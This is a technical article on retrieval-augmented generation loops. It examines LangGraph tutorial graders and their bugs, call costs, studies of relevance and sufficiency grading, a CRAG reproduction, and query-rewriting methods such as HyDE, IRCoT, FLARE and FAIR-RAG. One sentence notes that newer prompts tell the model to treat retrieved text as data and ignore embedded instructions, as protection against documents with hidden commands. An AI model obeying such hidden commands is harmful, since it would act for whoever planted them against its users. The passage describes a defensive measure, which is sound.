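An unsupported answer can pass all three graders because each is given only two of the three texts: the question, the passage and the answer. Suppose a part-time employee asks how much notice to give before leaving, and the retrieved passage says that full-time staff must give four weeks. The model answers "Four weeks." The relevance grader accepts the passage because it is about notice periods. The grounding grader finds "four weeks" in the passage but, without the question, can't tell that the answer concerns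 part-time staff. The answer grader accepts the answer because it gives a notice period. A single grader with all three texts could have caught the mismatch. The simplest fix is to add the question to the grounding prompt. Having the generator answer in full sentences also helps, because the passage clearly does not support the claim "Part-time staff must give four weeks' notice."

Copying prompts from one grader to the next introduces other errors. In the JavaScript version of the tutorial, the grounding and answer graders have the right prompts, but the description attached to their output format is still about the relevance of the retrieved documents. Mistral AI's graders have a rubric that specifies a score of 1 or 0, an output format that specifies yes or no, and code that accepts only the exact word "yes". If the model follows the rubric and returns a 1, the code treats a pass as a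 failure. Mistakes like these are easy to miss because the program still runs and gets a verdict. A developer can catch them by running each grader on a few cases with known verdicts before connecting it to the graph.

### Counting the model calls

The table shows how much processing one question takes if the search returns four passages each time and everything passes after at most one rejection. The last column is based on 250-token passages with no partial filtering, and excludes instructions, questions and answers.

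| What happens | Model calls | Passage tokens read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single-pass RAG | 1 | 1,000 |
| Every check passes | 7 | 3,000 |
| One grounding rejection | 9 | 5,000 |
| All four passages rejected once | 12 | 4,000 |
| One answer rejection | 15 | 6,000 |

The seven calls in a clean pass are four relevance grades, one answer and two checks. A grounding rejection adds a new answer and a new grounding check. If the relevance grader rejects all four passages, the run adds a rewrite and four more grades. An answer rejection adds the most calls because it comes last, so the run has to rewrite the question and repeat all seven. The example run in Gola's post made 15 calls this way. The relevance grader accepted all four passages and the first answer passed the grounding check, but the answer grader rejected it. After a rewrite and a new search, one of the four new passages failed and the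 second answer passed.

With k passages, a clean pass takes k + 3 calls, so retrieving ten passages instead of four raises the number of calls from 7 to 13. A model reads each passage three times on a clean pass (to grade it, to write the answer and to check the grounding), so reading the passages costs about three times as much as in single-pass RAG, even though a clean pass with four passages makes seven times as many calls.

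The tutorial grades its passages one after another, so a user waits for seven calls in a row. The relevance grades do not depend on each other, so LangGraph can run them in parallel, which reduces the wait to four stages. Running the grounding and answer checks in parallel would save another stage, but it would waste a call whenever the grounding check fails.

### The rewrite replaces the question

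The rewrite node stores its new question in the field that held the user's question. LangChain's *Graph API overview* explains that a new value overwrites the old one by default. The retriever, relevance grader, generator and answer grader then all work from the rewritten question.

Sometimes this is harmless. In Gola's run, "Explain how the different types of agent memory work?" became "How do the various types of agent memory function?" But a good search query is often narrower than the original question. To find out who married the publisher of *The North Star*, it makes sense to search for the publisher first. If the rewrite is "Who published *The North Star*?", the answer "Frederick Douglass" passes the answer check, and the user never learns that he married Helen Pitts Douglass. A second rewrite would start from the first one and could drift further.

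The fix is to store the user's question and the current search query in separate fields. The question never changes, and only the retriever uses the query. The rewriter then needs a list of the queries already tried, because at temperature 0 it will probably produce the same query every time if it gets only the original question.

Each search also overwrites the passages from the one before, so a second search that finds the marriage discards the passage that identified the publisher. For multi-hop questions, the loop should add new relevant passages to those already in the state and drop duplicates. LangGraph supports this through a reducer, a function attached to a state field to combine its old value with the new one.

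### A rejected answer comes back unchanged

After a failed grounding check, the tutorial runs the generate node again with the same prompt and passages, at temperature 0, so the model will most likely write the same answer. The grader, also at temperature 0, will most likely reject it again. Any variation comes from small irregularities in how the provider runs the model.

A better repair than raising the temperature is to have the grader list the unsupported claims, then put the rejected answer and that list into the next prompt with an instruction to remove or correct those claims. Raising the temperature would produce a different answer, but the model would have no information about what was wrong with the last one. Mistral AI's version requires its grounding grader to explain its score, but the code never passes the explanation to the generator, which gets the same prompt as before.

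Since no correction can supply a missing fact, one corrected attempt is a sensible limit, after which the graph should search again.

### Nothing counts the retries

The state has no field for the number of attempts, so the graph can end normally only when an answer passes every check. If the collection cannot answer a question, that may never happen. For example, if someone asks about parental leave and the collection contains only the tutorial's three blog posts, an accurate relevance grader rejects every passage, the model rewrites the question, and the search returns more irrelevant passages. The loop continues even if every grade is correct.

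LangGraph's recursion limit, a cap on the number of super-steps, eventually stops the loop. A super-step is one round of the graph's work, and nodes that run in sequence each take a separate one. According to LangChain's current documentation, the default limit in Python has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4 and was 10,000 in the versions just before. In JavaScript it is 25.

The Python default limit is far too high to protect this graph. The tutorial's two answer checks run on the edge that leaves the generate node, so a new answer and its failed grounding check use one super-step and two model calls. A run that kept failing the grounding check would make about 20,000 calls before LangGraph stopped it, and one that kept failing at search would make nearly 17,000. The JavaScript tutorial gives each check its own node and sets the limit to 50, so the same grounding loop would end after about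 50 calls.

Reaching the limit also produces an error instead of an answer. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the user nirgi reports that the error does not return partial results to the program that started the run. LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that an infinite loop is often the cause. *When a loop will not stop*, krishnaik.in's lesson on LangGraph 1.2, warns that raising the limit is almost never the fix. The lesson recommends keeping a counter in the state and adding a branch that ends the run when the count gets too high. The recursion limit can then be a backstop, set to a few dozen steps.

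The retry counter needs a test. Mistral AI added a counter with a default limit of three retries, but attached it to a reducer that adds each new value to the old one. The generate node also adds 1 to the old count before returning it, so the old count is added twice, and the sequence is 1, 3, 7 instead of 1, 2, 3. The loop stops after three answers instead of four. With the limit set to ten retries, it would stop after four answers instead of eleven. LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* shows the intended use of such a reducer, in which a node returns only the amount to add, which is 1 for a counter.

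When Mistral AI's loop runs out of retries, it returns the last answer without a warning, even though a grader has just rejected that answer. The loop should abstain, or at least mark the answer as unverified.

With these repairs, the control flow looks like this:

```
query = question
for each search, up to the limit:
    search with query
    grade the new passages against question
    add the relevant ones to passages
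    if there are any passages:
        answer question from passages
        if some claims lack support:
            write the answer once more, given a list of those claims
        if all claims have support and the answer addresses question:
            return the answer
    if another search is allowed:
        write a new query from question, past queries and what failed
abstain
```

With four passages per search and a limit of two searches, this loop makes at most 19 model calls, nine for each search and one for the new query. A fixed limit is a crude stopping rule because it doesn't depend on whether another search is likely to find anything.

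### What LangChain teaches now

LangChain's current documentation, *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph*, uses a different loop. The model decides whether to search and, if so, writes its own query. One call then grades all the retrieved passages together. If they pass, the model answers and the run ends. If they fail, a rewrite node rephrases the question and the model decides again whether to search. A run with a search takes three calls if the passages pass the first time (the query, the grade and the answer), and six if they are rejected once.

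This design no longer loses the user's question, because the grader, the rewriter and the generator all read it from the first message in the conversation. That works for a single question, but if the user asks a follow-up in the same conversation, the code will grade the new passages against the old question. An application that takes follow-up questions should store the latest one separately.

Newer prompts also tell the model to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any instructions in it, which gives some protection against documents that contain hidden commands.

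The new loop has no grounding check, so it avoids the futile second answer. It also has no answer check or retry counter. One verdict covers all the passages, so a single relevant passage can bring several irrelevant ones into the prompt. After a rejection, the model may also reply directly instead of searching again, and that reply goes to the user unchecked. This loop is cheaper to run than the 2024 tutorial's loop and closer to an agent, but it evaluates much less of its own work.

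### Wrong answers that pass every check

One of the demonstrations in the 2024 tutorial gives a wrong answer. When asked how chain-of-thought prompting works, the system answered that it repeatedly prompts the model to ask follow-up questions and creates a tree of thoughts. Those are features of two related methods, self-ask and tree of thoughts. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. The relevance grader had kept three of the four passages, and both later graders approved the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weak grader by today's standards, and a current model might well have caught the error.

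A better model does not help if no prompt contains evidence of the error. Suppose a firm's document collection includes a 2023 leave policy that gives parents 12 weeks of leave and a 2026 update that raises this to 16. An employee asks, "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The search returns the 2023 policy and three passages about other kinds of leave. The update, titled "Changes to family benefits", ranks fifth, just outside the results.

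The relevance grader accepts the 2023 policy, which is about parental leave. The model writes, "You get 12 weeks of parental leave." The grounding grader accepts the answer because it matches the policy, and the answer grader accepts it because it gives a number of weeks. The loop makes seven calls, never retries, and gives the employee the same wrong answer that single-pass RAG would have given after one call.

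Each grader's verdict is right for the text in its prompt, so combining the three checks into one prompt would not help. The loop can search again, but nothing triggers another search. Even if the update had ranked fourth, the grounding grader could have approved either number, since a passage supports each one.

The graders have no dates to work with. If every passage carries its document's date and the prompts include today's date, a grader can flag a three-year-old policy as possibly out of date and request a search for a newer one. The generator can also write "Under the 2023 policy, you get 12 weeks", which at least gives the employee a reason to check. The most reliable fix is outside the loop. If the firm marks the 2023 policy as superseded and excludes it from searches, the update moves up to fourth place and reaches the model on the first search.

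## Grading the retrieved passages

In a retrieval loop, relevance grades determine which passages the generator reads and whether the system searches again. Accepting a useless passage can do little harm if the grader also accepts three good ones, since the generator may ignore it. The same mistake can be more serious when the search found nothing useful, because the system then skips the new search it needed.

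### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Yan and colleagues compared CRAG's trained evaluator with the early 2024 version of ChatGPT on the PopQA search results. The evaluator judged 84.3% of them correctly. ChatGPT judged 58.0% correctly with a plain prompt, 62.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 64.7% with worked examples in the prompt. The evaluator had an advantage because it had trained on other PopQA questions built from the same templates. The paper doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so it is unclear which kind of error ChatGPT made.

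That split matters most when relevant passages are rare. For *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, Jeong (2025) collected 45,000 pairs of a business question and a news article, of which only 12.3% were relevant. A grader that rejected every article would be 87.7% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted but not trained for the task, was 88.5% accurate on the test pairs, but its precision was 0.52, meaning that nearly half of the articles it accepted were irrelevant. Its recall, the share of relevant articles that it accepted, was 0.77.

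Researchers who compare graders with people often report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. For the grader that rejects everything, both are 87.7%, so κ is 0. κ can also be near 0 despite high agreement when nearly everything passes. *ragR* (2026), a paper on a software package for building and assessing RAG, compared an automatic grader with human annotators on whether retrieved text supported individual statements. In one experiment they agreed on 98.7% of cases, but κ was −0.01 because they seldom picked out the same few unsupported statements, which are the ones that should trigger a retry in a loop.

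People disagree about relevance too. In *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024) had three raters judge each of 500 passages. All three agreed on only 351, so no grader can be expected to match human labels perfectly.

### A small classifier, a reranker or a prompt

A small trained classifier, like CRAG's evaluator, takes little compute per passage but needs labelled examples. Jeong started from Llama 3.2 1B, which accepted almost everything when prompted (precision 0.13, recall 0.92). After training, its precision rose to 0.78, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-4o-mini, but its recall fell to 0.67, so it missed a third of the relevant articles. The labels came from a larger Llama model, so these figures measure how well the small model imitates that larger model. Jeong also split the data by pair rather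 than by question, so the test set probably repeats the 160 training questions.

Labels that are easy to produce may be good enough for training a grader. Zhu and colleagues trained one grader on labels from two large models and another on CRAG's page-title labels. The resulting systems answered 67.2% and 67.0% of PopQA questions correctly by exact match.

A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each passage and scores the pair, usually to reorder search results. Many RAG systems already run one, and a threshold on its score turns it into a grader with almost no extra computation. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea against human labels from five years of TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search systems. They used the rerankers' own "true" or "false" outputs in one experiment and score thresholds in another.

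With the true-or-false outputs, the older monoT5 rerankers reached a κ of 0.24 to 0.43, Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, 0.38 to 0.48, and a prompted GPT-4o 0.42 to 0.50. GPT-4o matched or beat every reranker in four of the five years. The monoT5 models were weakest on the 2022 and 2023 tests, which used a different passage collection from their training data, while Rank1's scores fell less. Thresholds also have to be set carefully on labelled examples, and Meng and colleagues found that Rank1 was much less sensitive to the exact value.

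A prompted general-purpose model needs no training, and a developer can change its grading rule by editing a sentence, but it is usually the most expensive option per passage. Jev, a newer alternative that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, also takes instructions in ordinary language but returns only a choice, a score or a probability. It reportedly costs up to a hundred times less than a leading language model.

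A prompted model is the sensible way to start grading passages in a new application without labels. Once people have checked a sample of its grades, developers can use the grades to train a classifier or set a reranker's threshold.

### How often recent models accept irrelevant text

Two studies compare models with human labels in enough detail to count both kinds of error. *PrionNER* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to screen research abstracts for a dataset on prion diseases. People then reviewed 1,383 of the model's verdicts and found 91% correct. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked three smaller models whether whole Wikipedia articles were relevant to a search request. The human labels came from two test collections, from 2009 and 2010, in which assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. The ranges below cover both collections.

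| Grader | Study | Irrelevant texts accepted | Relevant texts rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | *PrionNER* | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Saha and colleagues | 20–22% | 28–39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Saha and colleagues | 17–19% | 36–43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Saha and colleagues | 70% | 6–10% |

The tasks differ too much to rank GPT-5.4 against the smaller models. It applied one fixed definition of the topic to short abstracts, while the smaller models handled 120 different requests and articles of up to 160,000 bytes. An article counted as relevant even if only one paragraph was. When Saha and colleagues had models highlight the relevant parts, precision tended to be low where those parts were a small fraction of a long article, which is a reason to grade short passages instead of whole documents.

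The table's acceptance rates for the three smaller models are for irrelevant articles ranked in the top 100 search results. At ranks 700 to 800, GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 11–12% of irrelevant articles. A RAG system grades only the top few results, where irrelevant passages most resemble an answer, so error rates measured on random irrelevant text will be too low.

Small open models also tend to overrate passages. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a yes-or-no scale, the models overrated 19–45% of all passages and underrated only 2–11%. They assigned nearly the same probability to wrong acceptances as to right ones, usually above 0.9, so a developer can't catch the wrong ones by discarding the less confident verdicts.

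Even a moderate error rate becomes serious if, as in the LangGraph tutorial, the loop searches again at this stage only when the grader rejects every passage. Suppose that a search returns k irrelevant passages and the grader accepts each with probability a. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − a)^k

If errors are independent, a grader with the 18.5% error rate from *PrionNER* has a 56% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of four irrelevant passages, and an 87% chance with ten. Real errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which lowers these figures, but a loop that searches again only when every passage is rejected will still miss many of the searches it should repeat.

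### Where to draw the line

A grader that scores passages on a scale leaves the developer to choose the cut-off, and the choice can matter more than the scale. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, had Jev label legal and legislative documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Experts had labelled the same documents. The published counts give the error rates for two possible rules:

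| Rule | Collection | Irrelevant documents accepted | Fully relevant documents rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accept "partially relevant" or better | Audit-court rules | 45% | 7% |
| | Legislative proposals | 26% | 10% |
| Accept only "relevant" | Audit-court rules | 7% | 40% |
| | Legislative proposals | 4% | 41% |

The model and its verdicts are identical under both rules. Moving the cut-off exchanges one kind of error for the other.

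The evidence favours lenient filtering. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which one model grades 20 passages and then answers from those above a threshold. On PopQA, exact match was 65.4% for ordinary RAG with all 20 passages. It rose to 67.2% with a threshold of 0.15, which kept about eight passages on average, but fell to 63.9% with a threshold of 0.3, which kept six, probably because the stricter filter removed some of the passages that contained the answer. Better grading would help more than a better threshold. On a meeting-summary task, replacing the model's grades with human ones raised F1 from 24.0 to 26.8 and cut the number of passages from 4.5 to about 1.

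Deciding whether to search again calls for a stricter rule, because wrongly accepting a passage ends the search. A single verdict can't be both lenient and strict, which is the best argument for a graded scale. CRAG already uses two cut-offs, a low one for dropping strips of text and a much higher one for relying on the retrieved text alone.

Yu and colleagues' results support the same design. Their models agreed with people less on a four-point scale than on yes-or-no judgments, mostly because they gave irrelevant passages middling grades. But when the researchers counted only the top two grades as relevant, the models overrated fewer passages than when asked for a yes or no. The number of levels seems to matter less. Fernandes and Pereira tried two, three and four levels for reranking, and NDCG on the top ten results stayed between 0.392 and 0.403.

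The levels need clear definitions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) splits each long question into parts and grades each passage by how many it answers. A passage gets 1 if it is related but answers none of them, 2 if it answers one, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. Counting answered parts lets a second reader check the grade, which is hard to do with a subjective label like "highly relevant".

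### What the CRAG reproduction found

Yalavarthi rebuilt CRAG with the original evaluator and its PopQA thresholds, but used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model, as the generator and planned for Wikipedia searches in place of Google. On 1,385 PopQA questions, CRAG scored 54.4% and single-pass RAG 51.4%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the scores were 85.2% and 84.8%. The paper also reports PopQA accuracy separately for each of CRAG's three actions:

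| Action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The 78.1% covers only the questions where the evaluator rated the search results Correct, while RAG's 51.4% covers all the questions. Yalavarthi treats the 26.7-point difference as an improvement over RAG, but RAG would also do better on the Correct group. Over the whole set, CRAG's net gain is about 42 questions. If all of them were in the Correct group, the gain there would be less than six points, and it could be larger only if CRAG did worse than RAG on the other questions. The 78.1% is still evidence that the evaluator can pick out questions with good search results.

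The three rows add up to the 54.4% total, and the Ambiguous row is for a version without web search. In the Incorrect group, the generator answered from memory. The main result therefore comes from a CRAG that grades and filters passages but never searches for more information. Adding Wikipedia raised accuracy on the Ambiguous questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, a gain of 3.7 points, not the 4.7 printed in the paper. Those 14 extra correct answers should have raised the total to about 55.4%. Instead it fell to 53.2%, so the other groups must have lost around 30 correct answers, and the paper does not explain why.

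Yalavarthi examined the evaluator with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the words of its input. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and the article about him, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150. When the question was paired with an article about mitochondria, the same word lowered the score by 0.280. A factually correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score, and the first part of the word "Titanic" lowered it heavily. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches entity names and does not judge meaning. This conclusion is plausible for a model trained on questions about named subjects, but the evidence is only nine hand-picked cases.

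The evaluator also put 88.3% of the science questions into the Ambiguous group. These questions rarely name a person, which fits the name-matching theory. But Yalavarthi kept the PopQA thresholds, while Yan and colleagues used different ones for science, so the thresholds may explain part of the result. Accuracy stayed high because Phi-3-mini could answer many of the questions from memory.

Religion questions did worst. The evaluator usually graded their search results Correct, yet only 2 of 40 answers were marked right. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were about the right person but didn't mention a religion. The scoring method may also be part of the cause. An answer must contain the exact reference string, so "Catholic" would fail if the reference were "Catholicism". With 40 questions and no examples, it is hard to know the cause.

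### Grading the whole set for sufficiency

A relevance grader can correctly accept passages that are on topic but lack the answer. A sufficiency grader checks whether the passages together allow a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues introduced this definition of sufficiency and tested several graders on 115 human-labelled cases. They made the cases hard by including closely related text that did not answer the question.

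Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, labelled 93.0% of cases correctly when its prompt included one worked example. The published rates imply that there were 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases, and that the model made four false acceptances and four false rejections. Without the example, it made 15 errors instead of 8.

FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading, reached 87.8% accuracy. It could not read the whole context at once, so the researchers split the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the set if any one piece was sufficient. FLAMe made ten false acceptances. With this method, each extra piece is another chance to accept a set by mistake, and a set whose facts are spread over several pieces cannot be recognized as sufficient. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer was right 80.9% of the time, but a live system has no reference answer.

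The same study shows why insufficient context is risky. Adding retrieved text made models abstain less often, even when the text did not contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. The effect on GPT-4o was small (34.4% to 31.2%). When retrieval led models to answer instead of abstaining, some of the answers were right, but many were wrong.

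Instructions make a large difference to how a model handles irrelevant passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction. A strict instruction thus prevents confident guesses from poor evidence, but it also keeps the model from using what it already knows.

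Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency grade with the answering model's own confidence. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from these two signals, and had the system abstain when the risk was too high. On the multi-hop test set HotpotQA, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% at the most cautious settings, compared with using confidence alone. On the harder MuSiQue questions, adding the sufficiency grade did not improve the same model's results.

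A verdict is more useful in a loop if it comes with a reason. The prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026) requires a true-or-false verdict on sufficiency and, if it is false, a short list of the missing facts, which can guide the next search. It also forbids the grader from using its own knowledge. Without that rule, a grader that can already name Frederick Douglass's wife might mark a set of passages sufficient even though it never mentions her. *MARA* (2026) adds a middle verdict, "partially sufficient", for sets that have some useful content but lack details.

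The grader should see exactly what the generator will see. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at HotpotQA questions for which the search had found all the required paragraphs. For 27% of them, the system lost the answer when it packed the text into a limited context. F1 was 0.20 on those questions and 0.61 on the rest. A sufficiency check on the full search results would still have passed the questions whose answers were lost.

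Grading passages individually is still useful when the whole set is graded, because one verdict on ten passages doesn't identify the three that should be removed. The two methods work best when a lenient filter is applied to each passage first, and a stricter check then tests whether the remaining passages are sufficient to answer the question.

### Passages that graders misjudge

A strict relevance prompt does the most damage on multi-hop questions. If the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, a grader looking for the answer rejects a passage that only names Douglass as the publisher. The passage about his marriage to Helen Pitts may fail even a lenient test, because it might not mention the newspaper. A grader that matches names, as CRAG's evaluator seems to, would then find no match between that passage and the question.

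Yu and colleagues found a related weakness with simpler questions. They took irrelevant passages and added an opening sentence that answered the question without using any of its words. For "do goldfish grow", the sentence said that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger. Most models gave these passages a 1 or a 2 out of 3 and rarely a 3. Some caution is reasonable, since the rest of the passage was still irrelevant, but the other half of the experiment suggests that wording affects the grades too much. When the added sentence was the question itself, Gemma rated most of the passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not.

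It is less certain how much shared wording explains grading errors in ordinary search results. Saha and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.26 to 0.28) between word overlap and the relevance that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to irrelevant articles. A plausible distractor can share a topic, a time or a type of person with the right passage without repeating the question's wording.

For multi-hop questions, the grader's prompt needs to include what the loop has found so far. Once the prompt contains "Douglass published *The North Star*", the marriage passage is clearly relevant. Grading by parts, as in TREC, also helps because a passage gets credit for answering one part of the question even if it doesn't answer the rest.

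A grader that reads one passage at a time cannot detect contradictions between passages. Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient, so a grader that reads the whole set and follows their definition should reject a set in which two policies give different numbers of weeks and nothing indicates which applies. It would still accept an outdated policy if that was the only one retrieved. People also struggle when the right answer changes over time, as with the name of the current US president. Zhu and colleagues' raters flagged 15 of 50 questions as difficult to label, and this was one recurring reason.

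## Rewriting the query and searching again

After a grader rejects the search results, the loop needs a different query, because the old one would return the same passages. The table shows seven ways to write one, each with an example for the question "Who married the publisher of *The North Star*?"

| Form of the query | Sample |
|---|---|
| Keywords | North Star abolitionist newspaper publisher wife |
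| Hypothetical answer | William Lloyd Garrison, who published The North Star, married Helen Benson. |
| Sub-question | Who published The North Star? |
| Latest reasoning step | Frederick Douglass published The North Star. |
| Draft answer plus question | Frederick Douglass published The North Star. His wife was Mary Pitts. Who married the publisher of The North Star? |
| Low-confidence span | Who was Frederick Douglass's wife? |
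| Named gap in the evidence | Frederick Douglass marriage |

The hypothetical answer has the wrong publisher, and the draft has the wrong first name for the wife. Models often make such mistakes when they write before they have the evidence, but the search can still succeed.

### Rewording the question

A system can write keywords or a hypothetical answer before its first search. Both restate the user's question in words more likely to match the right passage. Keywords suit a search engine, so CRAG uses them for its web search.

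Hypothetical answers suit embedding search. A short question and the paragraph that answers it are different kinds of text, so their embeddings may not be close. HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), a method from Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, has a language model write a passage that answers the question, then fetches the real passages whose embeddings are nearest to the invented one. It can also average several invented passages d₁ to d_N with the question q:

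v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Here f is the encoder and v is the list of numbers used for the search. The method relies on the encoder to keep the general topic of an invented passage and lose its false details.

With an encoder not trained on labelled search data, HyDE raised NDCG for the top ten results from 44.5 to 61.3 (out of 100) on a 2019 set of web queries. With a trained encoder, the gain was 5.3 points on that set and only 0.3 on the 2020 set, and using a smaller language model made the results slightly worse on both. Current embedding models are generally trained on such data, so the smaller gains are a better guide to what HyDE would add to them.

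HyDE also works best when the model already knows the answer. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested this type of rewriting on three fact-checking benchmarks and found that, on average, retrieval improved only when the reference evidence supported what the model had written. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found smaller benefits on subjects the model did not know. For ambiguous questions, the generated text helped find documents for the popular interpretation but not for less popular ones. This reliance on what the model already knows is a problem for retries, since many systems retrieve text precisely because the model lacks the knowledge.

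### Searching for something newly learned

Rewording a query can help when the right passage uses different words from the question. A query is a rewording if someone could have written it before seeing any results. A multi-hop question needs a query that contains something the system has just found. For example, if the model can't supply the name of the publisher of *The North Star*, the system has to find Frederick Douglass's name through a search before using that name in a query.

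Some sub-questions depend on the answers to others. "Who published *The North Star*?" can go to the retriever immediately, but "Who married the publisher?" has to wait until the system has found the publisher's name. If the sub-questions don't depend on each other, the system can search for all of them at once. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) split a question about Alan Turing's work into one query on theoretical computer science and another on breaking the Enigma code.

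IRCoT uses the model's latest reasoning step as the next query. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, give the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Wikipedia article on this roller coaster does not name the country. The model first infers that the company Mack Rides built it, and that sentence becomes the next query, which can retrieve the company's article. IRCoT adds each batch of paragraphs to the earlier ones and repeats until the model states an answer or has taken eight steps. With GPT-3 and a limit of 15 paragraphs, it found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the required paragraphs than a single search did across four multi-hop test sets.

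ITER-RETGEN generates a complete draft answer, then searches with the draft and the original question joined together. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, show how a wrong draft can still help. Asked for the height of the winner of a 2015 Australian football award, the model wrote that Jesse Hogan had won and was 198 cm tall. The height was wrong, but having Hogan's name in the query helped retrieve his article, which gives his height as 195 cm.

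Nearly all the benefit came from the second search. On HotpotQA, it raised the share of questions whose retrieved paragraphs contained the answer from 49.5% to 66.1%, and five more rounds raised it only to 67.1%. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, the share rose from 18.6% to 32.3% and then stayed within 1.5 points of that. Every round requires a full search and a full answer, which is why Tang and colleagues call latency the main drawback of this kind of loop.

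A completed reasoning step contains information the system already has, but the next search should look for information it still lacks. FLARE, the method in Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore has the model draft its next sentence and searches only if the model gave some token in the draft a low probability. On one multi-hop test set, searching with the next sentence led to 48.8% exact match, compared with 39.0% when searching with the previous sentence.

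The provisional sentence may contain the error the search is meant to correct. For example, Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware. If the model writes that he attended the University of Pennsylvania but is unsure of the name, a search for the whole sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE can delete the uncertain words and search with the rest, or turn them into a question such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Deleting them raised exact match from 48.8% to 51.0%, and on two other tasks deletion and questions worked about equally well. FLARE needs access to token probabilities, and it will not search if the model is confidently wrong.

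FAIR-RAG works from a list of what is missing. A grader turns the question into a checklist of facts to find, marks the ones that the passages confirm, and names the gaps. For "In what city was the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code buried?", the passages confirm that the scientist was Alan Turing, so the next query is "Alan Turing burial place". This query combines a fact already found with the one still missing. It is also the easiest kind to check afterwards, because the log records the gap it was meant to fill. (Turing was in fact cremated, so this particular gap might never close.)

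The checklist is harder to get right than the query. When Aghajani Asl and colleagues sorted 200 of the system's errors by cause, they attributed 24.5% to the grader that assesses the evidence and 1.5% to the step that writes the new queries.

### A fixed pipeline against an agent

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed pipeline with an agent that could choose whether to rewrite the query and search again. The fixed pipeline applied HyDE to every question and could pass the results to a reranker. The agent had a limit of three turns and no reranker.

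They used four datasets: financial questions (FiQA), general questions (Natural Questions), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), and questions from an English grammar forum, for which the system had to find earlier posts asking the same thing (CQADupStack). The first comparison measured rewriting alone, by NDCG for the top ten results:

| | Finance | General | Claims | Grammar | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
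| User's own wording | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Fixed pipeline | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Agent | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that rewriting generally helps and works best when the agent decides case by case. The averages support this, but on the finance and grammar questions, the user's original wording did better than both kinds of rewriting. Most of the fixed pipeline's average gain comes from the claims, which are statements rather than questions. Models also learn much of Wikipedia in training, so some of that gain may come from memory.

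The agent's freedom may not be the only reason it outperformed the fixed pipeline. The agent's rewriting prompt specified a suitable type of text for each dataset, such as a "longer factual statement" for claims, while the fixed pipeline's prompt always specified a passage answering the question.

The second comparison tested whether searching again could replace a reranker. It covered only the finance and grammar questions, because the agent would have taken more than seven days on each of the larger collections.

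| | Finance | Grammar | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single search, user's own wording | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| With reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| With rewriting and reranker | 51.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Agent free to search again | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The agent did worse than a single search with the user's own words. It searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, an average of 53% of the passages were the same as before. Its scores are almost identical to those in the rewriting test (43.2 and 44.3), so the extra searches changed very little.

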